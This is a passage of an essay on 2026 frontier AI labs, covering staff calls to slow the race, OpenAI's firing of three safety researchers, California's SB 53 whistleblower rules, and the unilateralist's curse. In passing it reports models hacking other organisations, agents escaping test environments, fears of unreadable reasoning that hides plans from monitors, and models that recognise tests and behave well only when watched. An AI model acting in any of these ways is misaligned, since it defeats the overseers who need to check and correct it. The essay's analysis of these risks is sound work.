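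Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of everyone who works at a frontier lab, which looks too high. On 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division. The three companies together had about 26,000 people, so even if all 1,386 signatories had worked there, they would have been only about 5% of the total. The share of senior researchers who signed was probably much higher.

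Many executives also signed, including Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

Their support makes it much harder for politicians to dismiss the concern as coming from a few unhappy employees. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet if they think they are alone, and the 1,300 signatures let them see that others share their concern.

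However, the statement did not ask the companies to do anything. An employee risks little by signing a request that the chief executive has also signed, and the chief executive can sign without changing what the company does. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. The executives who signed could start doing that without waiting for the US government to respond.

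### Speaking up inside OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all recently expressed alarm in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

They were particularly worried about losing the ability to read a model's reasoning. Since late 2024, OpenAI has had models that write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer, and people can check this writing for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs might reason in a form nobody can read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the three had raised concerns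 inside OpenAI about such designs.

OpenAI suspected three employees of leaking information about its secret designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages to the researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about why. In an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out. In a longer statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what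 the researchers had described, but they didn't say what the breach was.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI's reasoning readable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

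Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. A company also has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, since leaked designs could help a less careful rival catch up. Even Anthropic, which has since promised METR's staff access similar to an employee's, tells its staff not to share model designs with METR. But OpenAI is asking people to trust a finding that nobody outside the company can examine, and three people deny the part of it they know about.

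In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with others who work on safety. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Publishing these rules would be a better test of whether OpenAI meant it, since it could do so without revealing anything about the three. Until it does, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders nothing.

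### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives some lab workers a legal right to report danger. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and hurting someone (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

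The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

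The most useful protection is the rule on what each side must prove. Suppose a safety researcher warns a manager that a new design would let a model escape control unnoticed, and the company dismisses the researcher a month later. The researcher must show that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for a legitimate reason. If one of the three from OpenAI could meet the first requirement, the company would have to do more than cite a breach of trust.

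But the law's list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have counted as protected reports under these provisions, even if he had told METR about a catastrophic risk. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify, because his job was to make models more capable. He could still use California's older whistleblower law to report a violation of the transparency rules, but a company can create a serious danger without violating them.

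In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law for excluding contractors, consultants and outside auditors, and for setting a very high threshold for harm. An agent that keeps breaking out of its test environment might eventually cause a disaster, but an employee who reports the first few escapes could struggle to connect them to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Luskin also points out that the law doesn't spell out a right to back pay or damages. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under the law.

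No equivalent federal law had passed by early November 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness, a violation of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and twice the pay they had lost.

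Senator Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups support the bill. Grassley, its sponsor, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists it as still pending on 5 November.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could take away lab workers' main protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules. Workers could lose SB 53's section on whistleblowers unless the bill kept it or included something similar.

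### Protest or accident?

It is hard to tell how much of the change in 2026 came from staff protests, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only days before the July statement appeared. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the growing concern that the statement expressed. Both companies were also investigating how their own models had hacked other organisations, which would have been a good reason to pause even without the statement.

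After the attack, OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more money for intervening when models misbehave. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued the company in November. The attorney general blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit like this and a plan to sell shares to the public both give a company a financial reason to be careful, regardless of what its researchers think.

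Still, people inside a lab can affect how much everyone else learns from an accident. After the attack, OpenAI let METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days, with Korbak as their technical contact. Their report revealed how large the incident was. This cooperation may have done as much to inform the public as resignations or petitions.

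The dismissals probably didn't cause the outside checks that followed, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both already promised such checks in September. After the dismissals, Anthropic announced its access deal with METR, and OpenAI said it had tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. At most, the researchers' letter may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out.

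### Do departures leave labs less careful?

If the most worried people leave, the company may become more reckless. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly thirty people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. He thought they had given up one at a time, without coordinating.

OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up safety teams when their leaders left. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its team for aligning superintelligence in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and Brundage's team that October. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The company disbanded a third team in February 2026, although that team's leader stayed in a new role as "chief futurist".

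This pattern doesn't show that the departures caused the loss of care. Leike left because he already thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, so the neglect may have caused both his departure and the end of his team. A company that lets a whole effort depend on whether its leaders stay was probably not very committed to it in the first place.

Some evidence also points against a simple decline in caution at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company divided this team's work among other groups in July 2026, though OpenAI denied disbanding the team (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). But in early August, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. In the autumn it cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over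 safety concerns. The company could still act cautiously after losing many cautious people, though perhaps only because its models had become so dangerous that caution was harder to avoid.

Objectors who stay can become easy to ignore. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on, while the officials felt they had done their duty. A safety researcher whose warnings never change a decision may be in the same position. Coxon got more people to listen by leaving than he could have with any internal message.

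A researcher who leaves one lab may also make another more careful. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he still works on alignment, so the industry didn't lose his work. But this helps little if OpenAI is the lab that causes a disaster.

The effect of leaving also depends on the job. When Leike or Korbak leaves, a lab loses someone who worked to find and fix dangers, while the people who make its models more capable carry on. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure didn't reduce the number of safety researchers at Anthropic. Until the company replaced him, it was slightly less able to speed up the race he was warning about.

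## Can the belief that one lives at the hinge do harm?

In the third century BC, the scholar Li Si urged the king of Qin, one of seven rival states in China, to conquer the other six. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," he said, in a speech that MacAskill quotes. He warned that if the king didn't hurry, the other rulers would recover their strength and form an unbeatable alliance.

MacAskill cites the speech as an example of salience bias, the tendency to overrate whatever is close and vivid. He admits that he and Parfit were also open to confirmation bias, because they wanted the world to do much more about extinction risk. Someone in that position can overstate the danger without meaning to. People at AI labs have a further motive to believe the hinge claim, because it implies that their jobs are among the most important in history.

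These biases are part of the reason MacAskill finds the hinge claim fishy, but a person can be right that a moment is decisive and still do great harm by acting on that belief. Li Si wasn't simply deluded. The king had conquered all six states by 221 BC, and the unification of China has mattered a great deal ever since. But in 213 BC Li Si wrote the order to burn works of history and political thought, in 208 BC a rival at court had him executed, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards.

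### Singer's warning

Peter Singer, who came up with the drowning child example, worried that believing one lives at the hinge could lead people to excuse terrible acts. Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, granted that Karnofsky could be right and that people alive now may decide whether life fills the galaxy. But he warned that next to a future that large, every present problem except extinction can seem almost trivial, and almost anything that makes survival more likely can seem justified. Lenin and Stalin had justified their crimes by appealing to Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and the Nazis had justified theirs by the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich". Singer didn't suggest that anyone who now believes in the hinge would accept atrocities, but he noted that Marx hadn't expected a government to terrorise people in his name either.

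If a trillion trillion people could live in the future, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred trillion saves ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today. Someone who judges actions only by the number of lives they save would have to accept enormous harm to living people for a reduction in risk that nobody could detect.

On the EA Forum, one reader objected that the essay "proves too much", because a critic could have told the young Singer not to campaign for farm animals in case somebody used the suffering of billions of animals to justify violence. Another pointed out that failing to act can also be an atrocity, and gave the example of the rich countries that didn't intervene in the Rwandan genocide. A third replied that people can try to prevent atrocities while refusing to commit one, even to prevent something worse.

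That last reply seems the best answer to Singer's worry. His examples show that people who believe the hinge claim need some rules they won't break for the sake of the future, and that they should choose those rules before they feel under pressure. The examples don't show that the claim is false, or that nobody should act on it.

### What the belief could excuse at a lab

Nobody at a frontier lab is proposing anything like Stalin's crimes, but people can also use high stakes to excuse smaller wrongs. A company might hide a model's dangerous behaviour because the news would help its rivals, or cut short a safety test because a rival is about to catch up.

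Coxon described something like this after he resigned. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. Coxon had been there for only four months, so he may have missed a good deal. He left two months before he would have received his shares, which suggests he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

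People who believe the stakes are enormous can still disagree about what to do. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent was talking about national power, not the far future, but "nothing else matters" is the kind of thought that Singer feared. Taken literally, it would mean that the safety of whatever America builds doesn't matter either. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

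Karnofsky explains this kind of disagreement with two frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?*. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who builds powerful AI first. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that somebody builds it carelessly and everyone loses. He takes both seriously. But he expects people to give too much weight to competition, because helping the good side win is more exciting than preventing an accident, people are too confident that they know which side is good, and speeding up a favourite company's work can pay very well.

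In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky describes how the belief can backfire. He imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI will be extremely powerful and that building it too fast would be dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to understand, but misses the second and rushes off to make sure that the right people build AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen roughly this happen in several significant cases. He doesn't name them, so readers can't check them, but he had little reason to invent them, since they count against his own efforts to spread the idea.

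### When the most optimistic lab decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the curse in its title. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the person with the highest opinion of it decides for everybody. The more people who could take the step, the more likely that at least one has badly misjudged it. This happens even if they all care only about the common good and none tends to be too optimistic.

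Suppose five labs are each considering a step that is in fact dangerous, such as letting an AI train its successor without supervision. Each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe and going ahead. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten labs, the chance of at least one mistake would be 65%. If the five labs faced three such decisions in a row, it would be 79%.

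In reality the labs' mistakes aren't independent. Labs use similar methods, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so if one safety team misses a problem, the others may well miss it too. If all five labs always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them took the step would be only 10%, but if one took it they all would, and no lab would be in a position to warn the others. Labs also react to each other. Seeing four rivals hold back gives a company reason to reconsider, but it may try to go first if it expects a rival to go ahead.

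Some labs are also more careful than others. If four labs each had a 2% chance of misjudging the step and the fifth had a 30% chance, there would be a 35% chance that at least one took it. Making the four careful labs perfect would lower this only to 30%. Improving a careful lab's judgement may therefore do much less for everyone's safety than a rule that binds the least careful lab.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. A lab could similarly ask how good a step would look if every rival had considered it and decided against it. In one version of their model, if only one person can take a step, they should do so whenever they expect it to do any good. If four people could take it, each should hold back unless the expected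 benefit is at least as large as a typical error in their estimates. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

The group can also decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. They agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. AI companies could try something similar, but a vote among the companies would probably favour going ahead, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build don't run AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem, and also think there may be a moral case for giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which for frontier AI means everybody.

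A rule against acting alone could silence people who ought to speak. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for America, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now call progress came from people who defied the opinion of their time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against their advice.

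Some people who act alone still leave the decision to others. An employee who tells a regulator about a dangerous model lets more people decide what to do about it. A company that trains the model in secret makes the decision for everyone else, and so does an employee who publishes its design, because nobody can make the design secret again.

### A hubristic gamble?

In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon called the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble". People at Anthropic answer that somebody responsible has to be at the front of the race. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks they are trapped rather than hypocritical.

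Coxon accepts part of their answer. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. So he and his former colleagues mostly disagree about whether being more careful than a rival is careful enough. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence supports Coxon's view that it isn't.

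The unilateralist's curse also suggests how hubris could arise without anyone being unusually arrogant. People who doubt that they can be trusted with superintelligence are less likely to found a company to build it, so the founders will tend to include people who overrate themselves, even if most of them mean well. Lab leaders who think that only they can be trusted should remember that leaders of rival labs may think the same, and that they can't all be right.

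The labs can reply that modesty can do harm too, because if everyone who doubts themselves leaves, only the most confident people will be left to build AI. This is a good reason to let somebody outside the companies set limits for all of them, rather than rely on each company's modesty. A company that races because it thinks its rivals are irresponsible ought to welcome laws that would make them more responsible. According to Nolan, Pachocki says he favours binding rules as well as voluntary steps. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

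### Vigilance instead of haste

People can believe in the hinge without wanting to hurry. In *Call to Vigilance*, the last piece in his series on the most important century, Karnofsky wrote that the idea left him with "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance." Someone who hears that a company could be worth a billion dollars may want to start at once, but hearing that this could be the most important century should make them want to sit down and think. He asked readers to take whatever actions were robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later, rather than rush to "do something".

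This is nearly the opposite of what Li Si told the king, but it is hard to know which actions are robustly good. One of Karnofsky's examples was research on training AI to take account of human feedback, which arguably also sped up the whole field. Getting into a better position can have a similar drawback. An engineer who joins a lab to be ready for the crucial moment helps the lab in the meantime, and can keep deciding that the moment hasn't come.

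Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people living now and in the near future. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely to improve the far future as almost anything else, and would be worth doing even if we aren't at the hinge. Prindle Institute (2022) defends this approach, arguing that more just societies would be better able to deal with future crises and that the approach helps answer the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism. A reader on the EA Forum thought it extremely unlikely that fighting global poverty would reduce existential risk as much as AI safety research does, and Singer gave no argument that it would.

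His advice about means works better than his choice of cause. AI safety research passes his test, since human extinction would kill everyone now alive. So do protecting models from theft and promptly telling the public when one escapes from a test. These would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be no more important than the internet. Hiding an accident to protect a lab's lead fails the test, because the people it puts at risk are alive today and the benefit depends on a guess about who would otherwise win.

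### The danger of complacency

People who have heard too many warnings about decisive moments may ignore a real one. Karnofsky worries that this could happen with AI after a few alarming incidents make people take the danger seriously. Developers would then train their models to stop misbehaving, the incidents would become rarer, and most people would conclude that the problem was solved. But the training might have taught the models to behave well only when someone could catch them.

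AI companies already offer reassurance of this kind. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models usually seem better at doing what their users intend, although the consequences can be worse when they fail.

When Karnofsky described his scenario, he wrote that the AI systems of the time didn't really reason about whether anyone would catch them. In September 2026, Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." If a lab's new model passes more safety tests than the last one, it may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests.
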